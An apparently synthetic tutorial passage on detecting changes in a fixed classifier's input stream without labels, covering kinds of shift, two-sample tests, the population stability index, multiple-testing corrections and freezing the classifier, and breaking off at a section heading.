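# Detecting changes in a classifier's input stream without labels, using a fixed classifier and a baseline

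## What a change in a fixed classifier's outputs shows

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia, or messages into harmful and harmless. The people who run it want to know when new inputs stop resembling the ones they built it for. They usually have no correct answers to check its outputs against, but they do have the outputs. If the classifier is fixed, a change in its outputs proves that the inputs have changed.

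*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens with an imagined case in which a team trains a model in August to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months the model marks about 0.1% of the clinic's patients positive, but in January it marks 5% of the past week's patients positive. The model has not changed, so the X-rays must differ from those of the autumn. The 5% figure does not establish how many patients have pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true share may be even higher, because a model trained when the disease was rare should underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

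The reasoning takes a few lines to state exactly. Write f for the classifier and x for an input. Let p be the distribution of inputs in the reference data, the stored inputs that stand for normal operation, and q the distribution of inputs now. The output "positive" corresponds to a definite set A of inputs, namely all those on which f returns "positive". The probability of a positive output is then simply the probability that an input falls in A, which was p(A) before and is q(A) now. If p and q are the same distribution, these two numbers are equal, and the same goes for every other output f can give. So equal inputs guarantee equal outputs, and unequal outputs rule out equal inputs. Lipton and colleagues give this as their Proposition 5, with P and Q for the joint distributions of inputs and true labels:

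P = Q ⟹ p(x) = q(x) ⟹ p(f(x)) = q(f(x))

The inference holds even if the classifier is inaccurate. A rule that returned "positive" for every X-ray file above a certain size would support the same inference, though it might be poor at detecting the changes people care about. The inference also works in only one direction. An unchanged positive rate shows that A is as probable as before, but the inputs inside and outside A may have changed completely.

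The classifier f must stay the same function. A *fixed classifier* here is one whose weights, input processing and decision threshold all stay unchanged while it is used for measurement. If an engineer lowers the score at which an X-ray counts as positive, the set A of inputs classified as positive grows, and the positive rate rises on identical X-rays.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports how often a widely used commercial model warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with the alert threshold held fixed. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case in 2020, 9% of patients a day set off an alert (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after it, 21% did (1,363 of 6,634). If the vendor did not change the model during those weeks, the patient data had changed. Wong and colleagues point to cancelled elective surgery,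 which left sicker patients in the hospitals. The absence of healthier patients cannot explain the whole increase. If the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, the share would have risen to 14% (953 of 6,634), and the number of alerts would not have risen by 43%. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct.

### The running example

The following example is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. A messaging platform runs a fixed classifier over 2,000 messages a day and flags 2% of them, or 40 a day, as harmful. A labelled test before launch showed that the classifier catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The share of inputs that a classifier marks as positive is its *flag rate*. A *baseline* is a summary of the reference data to compare new data with, and the simplest one is the normal flag rate of 2%.

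These numbers fix the share of messages that are truly harmful. Flags come from two sources, harmful messages caught and harmless messages wrongly flagged, so with π for the true share:

0.02 = 0.90π + 0.01(1 − π)

Subtracting 0.01 from both sides leaves 0.01 = 0.89π, so π is about 0.0112, or 1.12%. That is 22 or 23 harmful messages a day. The classifier catches about 20 of them and misses about two. The other 20 flags fall on harmless messages. Half the flags are wrong even though the classifier flags only 1% of harmless messages, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 88 to 1.

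### Three kinds of shift

Suppose the flag rate now rises to 3%. The rise shows that the inputs have changed, but not how. Statisticians sort such changes by what they assume stays constant. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) formally defines the two most common assumptions.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input does not. For example, when a football tournament begins, talk of teams "destroying" each other may displace other harmless chat. Any particular text is as likely to be harmful as it was last month, but the classifier receives more of the texts it gets wrong. If the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged doubles from 1% to 2%, the flag rate rises to 3% with no increase in harm.

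Under *label shift* the proportions of the classes change, while the inputs within each class look the same as before. Say a gang of fraudsters doubles its output of the usual fraudulent messages, and the harmful share doubles with it, from 1.12% to 2.25%. The classifier still catches 90% of harmful messages and still wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, so the flag rate is 0.90 × 0.0225 + 0.01 × 0.9775, again 3%. (It rises by half and not by double because the wrong flags hardly move.)

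The platform sees 60 flags a day during both the tournament, when about 20 of them are right, and the fraud wave, when about 40 are. Tasche makes the general point that, without labels for the new data, joint distributions of inputs and labels that agree on the inputs are indistinguishable. Choosing between label shift and covariate shift therefore requires outside knowledge. One guide, which Lipton and colleagues take from earlier work, is causal direction. Label shift is the more natural assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift is more natural when the input causes the label. Under label shift, the platform can work back from the new flag rate to the new true rate.

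*Concept drift* here means only a change in the probability of the label given the input. For example, if the platform starts counting gambling adverts as harmful and people keep sending the same messages, the true share of harmful messages jumps, but the flag rate stays at 2% because the classifier's inputs have not changed. No test on the inputs or on a fixed classifier's outputs can detect this kind of drift. *What Changed?* (2026) makes the same point about detectors that look only at inputs. It also finds that detectors that track the error rate attribute every alarm to concept drift, even on streams where only the inputs have changed.

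Real changes seldom fit only one category. Label shift normally alters the probability of the label given the input. In the fraud wave, the probability that a flagged message is harmful rises from 51% to 67%, though the text of such messages is no different. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the kinds of shift occur together more often than not. Wong and colleagues attributed the rise in sepsis alerts to a different mix of patients. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the same model in April 2020. They write that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Both explanations can be true, and we can't tell from the alert rate alone how much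 of the rise is due to each.

The names for these changes are less standardized than their definitions. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data. They note that it is commonly divided into "real" drift (a change in the distribution of the label given the input) and "virtual" drift (a change in the distribution of the inputs). *Time to Retrain?* (2024) criticizes the interchangeable use of "concept drift" and "data drift". Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, use "label drift" for shifts in the model's predictions, which is not label shift as defined above. Readers of a paper or vendor's manual on drift should therefore check which distribution the author means.

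### What can change upstream, and why labels are missing

An *upstream change* is any change in what reaches the classifier. It may be a change in the population, as with the football fans and the fraudsters, or in the equipment and software between the population and the classifier. Finlayson and colleagues list examples from hospitals: new scanners, a new edition of the diagnostic codes, an update to the records system that silently redefines a variable, and payment rules that lead doctors to record sepsis more often. Naveed and colleagues also list bugs in the data pipeline, which can result in missing or corrupted values.

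The upstream component can also be another model. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, drawing on experience at Google, warn in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a model's output may change whenever the model is updated, and that even an improvement can harm a second model that uses this output as input. If the upstream model was miscalibrated, the model that uses its output probably learned to compensate, and a silent correction then causes errors. On the messaging platform, the upstream model could be one that translates foreign messages into English before the classifier reads them. A better translator might change the flag rate even though users write the same things as before.

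Some upstream changes can go undetected. Finlayson and colleagues list a new, more sensitive blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, as a technical change that clinicians should watch for. Two of the hospitals in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* made this upgrade in 2015, but the monitoring pipeline detected no shift. It detected shifts at another hospital when the number of two other blood tests changed.

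If labels were prompt and complete, much of this would matter less, because the platform could track its error rate directly. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes two obstacles, delay and selection, which combine into four settings. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) represents both with a single quantity, the time at which an input's label becomes known, which may be infinite. The messaging platform has both problems. User complaints arrive days late, and moderators review only the messages the classifier has flagged. The two harmful messages a day that it misses may therefore never be labeled, and an increase in misses would not appear in the moderators' figures.

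*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measures how delayed labels affect the detection of a simulated decline in a mental-health classifier. An alarm was set to fire when precision (the share of positive outputs that are correct) fell by more than 5%. With instant labels, it fired soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several steps, and with labels a month late, it never fired within the simulation. The last result is partly due to the set-up, since a month's delay took up 18 of the 20 steps, but a year's delay is arguably the realistic case for mental-health outcomes. Monitoring the inputs did not help either, because tests on the most important input features found no detectable shift.

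### Chance, false alarms and power

Proposition 5 applies to distributions, but a monitor has only samples from them. The platform's expected count is 40 flags a day, but even if nothing has changed, the count might be 34 on one day and 46 on another. Statistical testing provides a rule for distinguishing this ordinary variation from a real change.

A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the explanation being tested. Here, the null hypothesis is that today's messages come from the same distribution as the reference data, so each still has a 2% chance of being flagged. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If messages arrive independently, 46 or more flags occur on nearly one normal day in five, so the p-value for 46 flags is about 0.19. For 60 flags, it is about 0.002. According to Stark (2016), a small p-value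 means that either the null hypothesis is wrong, or it is right and something unlikely happened. The probability that nothing has changed also depends on how often the stream changes, which the test does not measure, so a p-value of 0.002 does not mean that this probability is 0.2%.

To turn this into a monitor, the platform picks a *significance level* in advance, say 1%, and raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below it. For 2,000 messages, that means an alarm at 56 or more flags. An alarm when nothing has changed is a *false alarm* (or Type I error), and this rule produces about three a year. The *power* of the test is the probability that it raises an alarm when a given change has happened. A single day's count triggers the alarm with probability 72% if the true flag rate has risen to 3%, and 21% if it has risen to 2.5%.

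Reducing false alarms also reduces the test's power. Raising the alarm threshold from 56 flags to 62 brings false alarms below one day in a thousand, but the chance of catching the rise to 3% on a given day drops from 72% to 41%. The University of Toronto's *Power and Type I and Type II Errors* describes the extreme case, a significance level so low that the test may never reject the null hypothesis even when the truth is far from it. More data eases this trade-off, but it also makes very small changes statistically significant. On a million messages a day, a move in the flag rate from 2% to 2.05% would give a p-value well below 0.001, though nobody on the platform would notice the difference. The University of Texas' *Type I and II Errors and Significance Levels* describes confusing statistical with practical significance as a common mistake. It matters particularly here because distributions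 shift constantly in practice and many of the shifts are benign, as *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) observes.

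## Choosing which outputs to compare and which test to use

A daily flag count discards most of what a classifier computes. The platform's classifier turns each message into a long list of internal numbers, reduces them to a score between 0 and 1, and flags the message if the score passes a threshold. The platform could monitor the output of any of these stages, or the messages themselves. It could also train a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones. Each signal needs a suitable *two-sample test*, which checks whether two samples (here the reference data and a recent batch) come from the same distribution.

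### Hard decisions and the chi-squared test

Final decisions take the least storage, and the usual test for them is Pearson's chi-squared test. It starts from a table of counts with one row for the reference data, one row for the new batch and a column for each class. If nothing has changed, both rows should have about the same proportions. The expected count E in a cell is therefore its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. With O for the observed count, the statistic is a sum over all cells:

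X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

If there are C classes and the input stream has not changed, X² approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, which software can use to compute the p-value.

Suppose the platform's reference data hold 20,000 messages, 400 of them flagged, and today's 2,000 messages include 60 flags. The pooled flag rate is 460 in 22,000, so the expected number of flags today is 41.8. X² is 8.9, and the p-value is about 0.003. The test detects only changes in the proportions of the predicted classes.

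The batch size needed to detect a given rise follows from a standard approximation. Let p₀ be the baseline flag rate and p₁ the new one. For 80% power at the 5% level, the batch needs

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

messages. The 1.96 is the number of standard deviations beyond which 5% of a normal curve lies, counting both tails. The 0.84 is the number that leaves 80% of the curve on one side. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the bracket is (1.96 × 0.140 + 0.84 × 0.171) / 0.01, or about 41.8, and its square is about 1,750. That is slightly less than a day's messages.

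This figure assumes a baseline so large that its sampling error hardly matters. If the baseline is only as big as the new batch, each needs about 3,800 messages. Smaller changes take many more messages to detect. A rise to 2.5% takes about 6,600, more than three days' worth, even with a large baseline. At the stricter 1% level used earlier, with alarms only for rises, detecting a rise to 3% takes about 2,200 messages.

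### Scores and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

Scores preserve how close each message came to the threshold. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of scores without assuming any particular shape for their distributions. Write F_p(z) for the share of reference scores at or below z, and F_q(z) for the same share in the new batch. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

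Suppose the football tournament raises the scores of a tenth of the platform's harmless messages from about 0.1 to about 0.3, still well below the threshold. The flag count stays the same, but the share of scores below 0.2 falls by about ten percentage points, which the test easily detects.

The same test is poor at detecting changes confined to a small share of the messages, which matters when positives are rare. With 2,000 messages and a large baseline, the gap has to reach about 0.03 to be significant at the 5% level (the critical value is roughly 1.36/√n). If the flag rate rises from 2% to 3% and the other scores keep their relative positions, the largest gap is only about 0.01. A gap of that size would become significant only after around 18,500 messages, or nine days. Comparing flag counts would detect the same change in less than one day. A platform that flags 2% of messages should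 therefore test the flag rate as well as the scores.

The Cramér-von Mises test adds up the squared gaps between the same two cumulative distribution curves along the whole range, so many moderate gaps can count for more than one large one. For a single score, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves. It grows as the scores move further, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic cannot exceed 1.

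A classifier with more than two classes produces a *score vector*, with one score per class. The simplest approach is to run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each class's scores and divide the significance level by the number of classes.

### Internal features, raw inputs and maximum mean discrepancy

A network's internal features are the numbers it computes before the final scores, often hundreds per input. Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how they vary together. For example, links and new accounts might each be as common on the platform as they were last month, but the links now come mainly from new accounts. The joint distribution of the features would then change even though each feature's own distribution stayed the same.

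*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares all the features jointly. It needs a *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Rabanser and colleagues used

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. They set σ, which determines how quickly similarity fades, to the median distance between inputs in the two samples. In words, the statistic is

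MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If both samples come from the same distribution, new inputs resemble old ones as much as old ones resemble each other, and the terms cancel except for random variation. A *permutation test* finds the p-value by pooling the inputs, relabeling them "old" and "new" at random, and recomputing the statistic, typically hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of these relabelings in which the statistic is at least as large as it was with the original labels.

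With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so enough data will reveal any change in the features. This can take a lot of data, because the test loses power as the number of features grows. The computation also grows with the square of the sample size. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, ran an approximation on a table of 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. It took under three seconds per batch of 2.75 million rows, while the exact method took 36 seconds on a subsample of 3,000. Part of the speedup came from replacing the permutation test with a fixed threshold.

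Pullu and colleagues also show that testing each column separately can miss changes in the relationship between columns. They used artificial data streams in which the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs does not, and they gave each test both the inputs and the labels. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on separate columns missed every change in two of the five families of streams, while MMD detected the changes in all five. A monitor without labels could not repeat this result, because it depends on the labels, but separate tests have the same weakness for any group of columns whose relationship changes.

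The least-squares density difference (LSDD) is another joint measure. It estimates the squared difference between the two probability densities, added up over all possible inputs.

All these tests also work on numeric raw inputs. For images, a team can run one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test per pixel, or MMD on whole images. Messages must first be converted to numbers, such as their length or the output of a separate language model. Tests on raw inputs can detect changes that don't affect the classifier's outputs, and many of those changes will be harmless.

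### A classifier trained to tell old data from new

The platform can also train a second classifier to distinguish the reference messages, labeled "old", from the recent ones, labeled "new". It trains the classifier on half of each group and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the groups are the same size and nothing has changed between them, the classifier can do no better than chance, so the number of correct answers among N held-out messages follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5. With 1,000 held-out messages, an accuracy above about 53% is significant at the 5% level.

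The platform trains this second classifier afresh for each comparison, so it is not a fixed classifier. If it succeeds on messages it did not see in training, that is evidence of change. It can detect any difference its design allows it to learn, including trivial ones such as a date printed in every message. Its most confident answers also help to find examples of what is new. However, training uses half the data and must be repeated for every batch.

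### Which signal detects the most

Rabanser and colleagues carried out the founding comparison of these signals. They trained classifiers on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), each with ten classes. They then changed the test images in ten ways. Three added noise at different strengths, and three combined rotation, displacement and zoom at different strengths. The other four were adversarial changes (small alterations calculated to mislead a classifier), the removal of images from one class, and two mixtures of altered images and altered class proportions. For most types of change, they altered 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. They ran all tests at the 5% significance level and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

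The table gives the share of these simulated shifts that each method detected, by the number of new images. Each "compressed image" is a set of 32 numbers that an untrained network with random weights computes from an image. Rabanser and colleagues did not run MMD on 10,000 images because it required too much computation.

| Signal | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
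| Score vectors | Kolmogorov-Smirnov, per class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Score vectors | MMD | 35% | 50% | – |
| Hard decisions | Chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Compressed images | Kolmogorov-Smirnov, per number | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Compressed images | MMD | 43% | 61% | – |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov-Smirnov, per pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | – |
| Old-versus-new classifier | Binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |

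Separate tests on the score vectors did best at all three sample sizes. At 100 images, they detected more than twice as many shifts as testing the same classifier's hard decisions, so a team that stores only decisions loses a lot of statistical power. The old-versus-new classifier did badly on small samples, probably because 100 images leave it little to learn from.

These percentages are averages over a particular mix of shifts, and the individual results range widely. With score vectors, the tests needed only 20 images to detect every instance of one combined shift, in which all the new images came from a single class and some were also distorted. They detected the faintest noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. When images were removed from one class, which directly changes the class proportions, they detected the shift 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.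 A different mix would have produced different averages, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the percentages, and small differences in the ranking may be due to chance.

The tests also detected a difference between MNIST's original training and test sets, although the split was supposedly random. The difference was real, as sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A data set chosen as an example of "no change" may therefore still contain a change.

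Pullu and colleagues reran part of this comparison, and their results differed from the original figures by three to five percentage points on average. They tested raw pixels and random projections of them, but not the classifier's outputs, so they did not check the main finding. Their results do show one advantage of using outputs. At 1,000 images, their pixel-by-pixel tests detected none of the adversarial changes to CIFAR-10, and MMD on the pixels detected 7%. The score tests of Rabanser and colleagues had detected 83% across both collections. Adversarial changes are designed to alter the classifier's output while barely altering the pixels.

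The ranking is different for medical images. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared score tests with MMD on internal features, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They simulated changes in how common a disease was, in the mix of scanners and in the proportion of women among the patients. Score tests clearly did best when the share of each diagnosis changed, but most feature tests did much better when the images changed for other reasons. With 250 mammogram examinations, the score test detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while the feature tests detected at least 80%, except when the network's weights were random. On chest X-rays, the score test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women.

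A good pneumonia classifier should give similar scores to similar lungs, whichever scanner took the picture, so its scores may not reveal a change of scanner. Its internal features are also tuned to diagnosis, so Roschewitz and colleagues recommend features from a network trained without diagnostic labels. They also summarize an earlier benchmark by Koch and colleagues on retinal photographs, in which MMD was less accurate than tests on the classifier's scores and than classifiers trained to tell old images from new ones. MMD is therefore not reliably better on medical images, and its results depend on the features it receives.

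The two kinds of signal can be combined with little extra computation. Roschewitz and colleagues run one score test per class and one MMD test on features, and divide the significance level among them. On the messaging platform, the score tests would be more likely to detect a wave of fraud, while the feature test would be more likely to detect a new translation model that changes the style of harmless messages but not their scores.

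*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) evaluates tests from two software libraries on aerial photographs, in batches of 16 to 64. The new photographs came from a different collection, on which one classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. The Cramér-von Mises test on internal features detected this change consistently even in batches of 16, while a test using the Hellinger distance, another measure of how two distributions differ, needed larger batches. However, the main results don't show which test is best, because they include no false-alarm rates and a test that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

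The same study shows why it helps to compare batches rather than single inputs. Methods that judged one photograph at a time had to misclassify 83% to 88% of the normal photographs to catch 95% of those from the other collection. Averaging over 64 photographs can make a difference obvious even when it is too small to identify any one of them.

For models that use tabular data, another option is to compare *feature attributions*, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. *Explanation Shift* (2023) argues that changes in the distribution of attributions are more informative than changes in the inputs or predictions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares this approach with several of the tests above, mainly on census and synthetic data. The method's developers ran both evaluations, and neither settles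 whether the advantage would hold for text or images.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the *population stability index*, or PSI, to check whether current borrowers resemble those in the data behind a credit-scoring model. They divide the scores into B bins, often ten, and compare the share of scores in each. With p_i for the share of reference scores in bin i and q_i for the share of new ones,

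PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i)

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so any difference increases the index. Lewis introduced the usual rule of thumb in a 1994 credit-scoring text. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) reports that, under this rule, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one.

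This rule would fail on the messaging platform. With two bins, "flagged" and "not flagged", a rise in the flag rate from 2% to 3% gives a PSI of 0.004. The flag rate would have to reach about 8.6% for the PSI to pass 0.1. But with 2,000 messages and a large baseline, a PSI above 0.0019 is significant at the 5% level.

That critical value comes from the distribution of the index when nothing has changed. For small differences, ln(q_i / p_i) is close to (q_i − p_i) / p_i, so the index is close to Σ (q_i − p_i)² / p_i. If a reference sample of size m and a new sample of size n come from the same distribution, the average of (q_i − p_i)² is p_i(1 − p_i)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by p_i and adding up the bins gives

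expected PSI ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

An unchanged stream therefore produces a positive index on average, and this average is larger for smaller batches. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) gives the full distribution as (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The paper's simulation appears to support this, but it uses ten bins and 500 observations in each sample, for which the formula gives a mean of 0.036. The paper reports a theoretical mean of 0.018, which would fit samples of 1,000 or a baseline without sampling error.

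Karasan and Hekimoğlu derive similar results for two related measures. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i), is about half the PSI when nothing has changed. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* averages the divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and is about an eighth of the PSI. Each measure therefore needs its own threshold. With suitable thresholds, the choice of measure hardly matters in large samples. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the PSI had 32% power and the Jensen-Shannon divergence 27% with 200 observations in each sample, and both had about 96% with 1,000. A practical advantage of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is that it remains finite when one sample has an empty bin, whereas the PSI becomes infinite.

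### Why the index raises false alarms in small batches

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often common monitoring tests raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh used a census data set with 14 features as the reference, drew daily batches at random from the same data, and repeated a 30-day simulation with five random seeds. The PSI, with ten bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 1.6 days on average with batches of 200, and hardly ever with batches of 300 or more.

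The expected value explains part of this. With ten bins, a batch of 50 and a large reference sample, the index averages 9/50, or 0.18, when nothing has changed. A threshold of 0.2 is barely above that. With a batch of 200 the average is 0.045, and the threshold is far away. The chi-squared formula turns these figures into predicted alarms, assuming that the 14 features are independent:

| Batch size | Expected PSI | Predicted alarm days, one feature | Predicted alarm days, any of 14 features | Alarm days observed by Singh |
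|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 10.5 | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | below 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.6 |

If an alarm on any feature counts as an alarm for the day, the formula matches the result for batches of 50. It predicts far too few alarm days for the larger batches. For batches of 200, it predicts about one alarm day in 10,000, while Singh observed about one in 19.

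The formula is an approximation, but its error in ordinary small samples is too small to explain this. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) reports a million simulations of the index with ten equally likely bins and a threshold of 0.25. When nothing had changed, the index exceeded the threshold in 23.6% of samples of 50 and 0.9% of samples of 100, compared with 18.7% and 0.3% under the formula. In samples of 200, the simulated rate was zero to four decimal places.

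Uneven bins are a likelier cause. Many census features, such as sex or country of birth, do not divide into ten equal groups, and some of their values are rare. A bin that holds 1% of the reference data will be empty in 37% of batches of 100 and 13% of batches of 200. Software usually replaces the zero with a small number to avoid an infinite index, but the index can still be large. Singh does not explain how the study handled empty bins or combined the features, so this is a guess. The safe minimum batch size for the PSI depends on the bins, the number of features and the threshold, so it will not always be 200.

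Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to set the threshold by simulation instead of with the chi-squared formula. The team draws a random sample of the planned batch size from the baseline proportions, computes the index, and repeats this many times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the simulated indexes exceed. The simulation must treat empty bins the same way the live monitor does. For anyone who uses the formula, Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected observations per bin, and preferably ten. A batch of 500 messages would meet the stricter standard for the platform's bin of flagged messages.

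With a calibrated threshold, trivial changes again become statistically significant in large samples. Potgieter and colleagues therefore test the null hypothesis that no bin has changed by more than a tolerated amount. The team monitoring the classifier chooses that amount, and the test raises an alarm only if there is significant evidence of a larger change. On the platform, tolerating any flag rate up to 2.5% would raise the alarm threshold at the 1% significance level from 56 flags a day to about 68. The test would then have less power to detect changes just above the tolerated size.

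The tolerated change should suit a rare class. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a measure of *effect size* that divides each change in a proportion by √(p(1 − p)) and averages the results. They suggest treating values above 0.1 as important. A rise in the flag rate from 2% to 3% scores only 0.07, although it means 50% more flags for the moderators. Another measure in their review, the largest relative change in any bin, gives 0.5 for the same rise. The relative change is more useful for a platform whose moderators have to read every flag.

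### Testing many features at once

Testing more features gives a monitor more chances of a false alarm. If the platform tests 14 independent features at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the overall significance level α by the number of tests K, so the monitor raises an alarm only if some p-value is below α/K. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the overall false-alarm rate is at most K × α/K = α, whether or not the features are independent.

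The correction reduces power. For 14 tests at an overall level of 5%, each test has to use a level of 0.0036, so detecting a rise in the flag rate from 2% to 3% with 80% power takes about 3,040 messages instead of 1,750. If the features overlap, the correction is stricter than necessary. In the extreme case of 14 copies of the same feature, the overall false-alarm rate would be 0.36% instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test can recover some of the lost power. It repeatedly shuffles whole messages between the old and new samples, records the smallest of the 14 p-values each time, and compares the smallest p-value from the original samples with these. Because each message keeps all its features together, the test takes their overlap into account.

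The Bonferroni correction also helps explain why score vectors did so well in the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues. A classifier summarizes each input in a few scores, so testing the scores requires fewer tests and a smaller correction than testing the pixels. With ten classes, each score test had a significance level of 0.005, while with 784 pixels per MNIST image, each pixel test had a level of about 0.00006. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests with this correction performed about as well as MMD, which needs only one test.

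The results in Singh's study do not support its conclusion that the correction substantially reduces false alarms. The study gives the corrected significance level for 14 features as about 0.007, which is the level for seven. More seriously, the false-alarm counts for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, MMD and LSDD are identical with and without the correction at every batch size. Actually lowering the level from 0.05 to either corrected value should have visibly changed the counts.

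The uncorrected alarm counts are also suspiciously low. Over 30 unchanged days, a single test at the 5% level should raise an alarm on about 1.5 days, and 14 separate tests on up to 15. In Singh's simulation, all three methods averaged between 0 and 0.6 alarms. Over all batch sizes and seeds, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised 11 alarms in 1,500 days, while a single test would be expected to raise about 75. The software may have applied a correction in both versions, which could explain the Kolmogorov-Smirnov results but not those of MMD and LSDD, because each of these tests all the features at once.

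The study's comparison of power is a little more informative. When Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the change on up to 90% of days and the old-versus-new classifier on up to 46%. MMD detected almost nothing. Age was only one of 14 features, and Singh doesn't mention rescaling them. If they weren't rescaled, features with large numerical values would dominate the distances that MMD uses, and a 20-year change in age would barely affect those distances. That would be a weakness of the set-up more than of MMD, but a team using default settings could easily have the same problem.

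No correction helps with features that change by design. In their test on the Trendyol table, Pullu and colleagues deliberately kept ID-like columns and took the reference rows and new rows from different positions in the data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests raised an alarm on every batch, changed or not, because the values in those columns hardly overlapped between the two sets. The same would happen if the platform tested message numbers or timestamps, which are always higher today than in the reference data, so it should exclude such columns before choosing a test.

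## Freezing the classifier and building the first baseline

A difference between two sets of outputs is evidence that the inputs changed only if the same classifier produced both sets. Before testing starts, the platform therefore has to freeze its classifier, have a way to detect if anything changes, and collect reference data that represent normal operation.

### What to freeze

The weights are only one of the things that determine a classifier's output. A team should record everything in this table and keep it unchanged:

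| Part | What to record | How it might change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A checksum of the file (a short code that changes if any part of the file does) | Scheduled retraining, or compression to a lower numerical precision |
| Input processing | The code and settings that clean, shorten and split the text | A new maximum message length |
| Prompt and settings, if the classifier is a language model | The full prompt, the temperature (which controls randomness) and the amount of reasoning | An edit to a shared prompt |
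| Decision threshold | The number itself | A manager lowers it to catch more fraud |
| Software and hardware | Library versions and type of processor | A routine upgrade, or a badly configured server |

Errors in what the last row covers can be serious. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to one of its models and went undetected for weeks. It also cites three incidents that year in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message).

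The amount of reasoning belongs on the list because the same model is a different measuring instrument with reasoning on than with it off. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) further trained a small language model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to test questions hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew.

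The platform can still update the classifier that moderators rely on if it keeps a frozen copy that scores the same messages for monitoring only. The platform then has to score each message twice.

### The replay set

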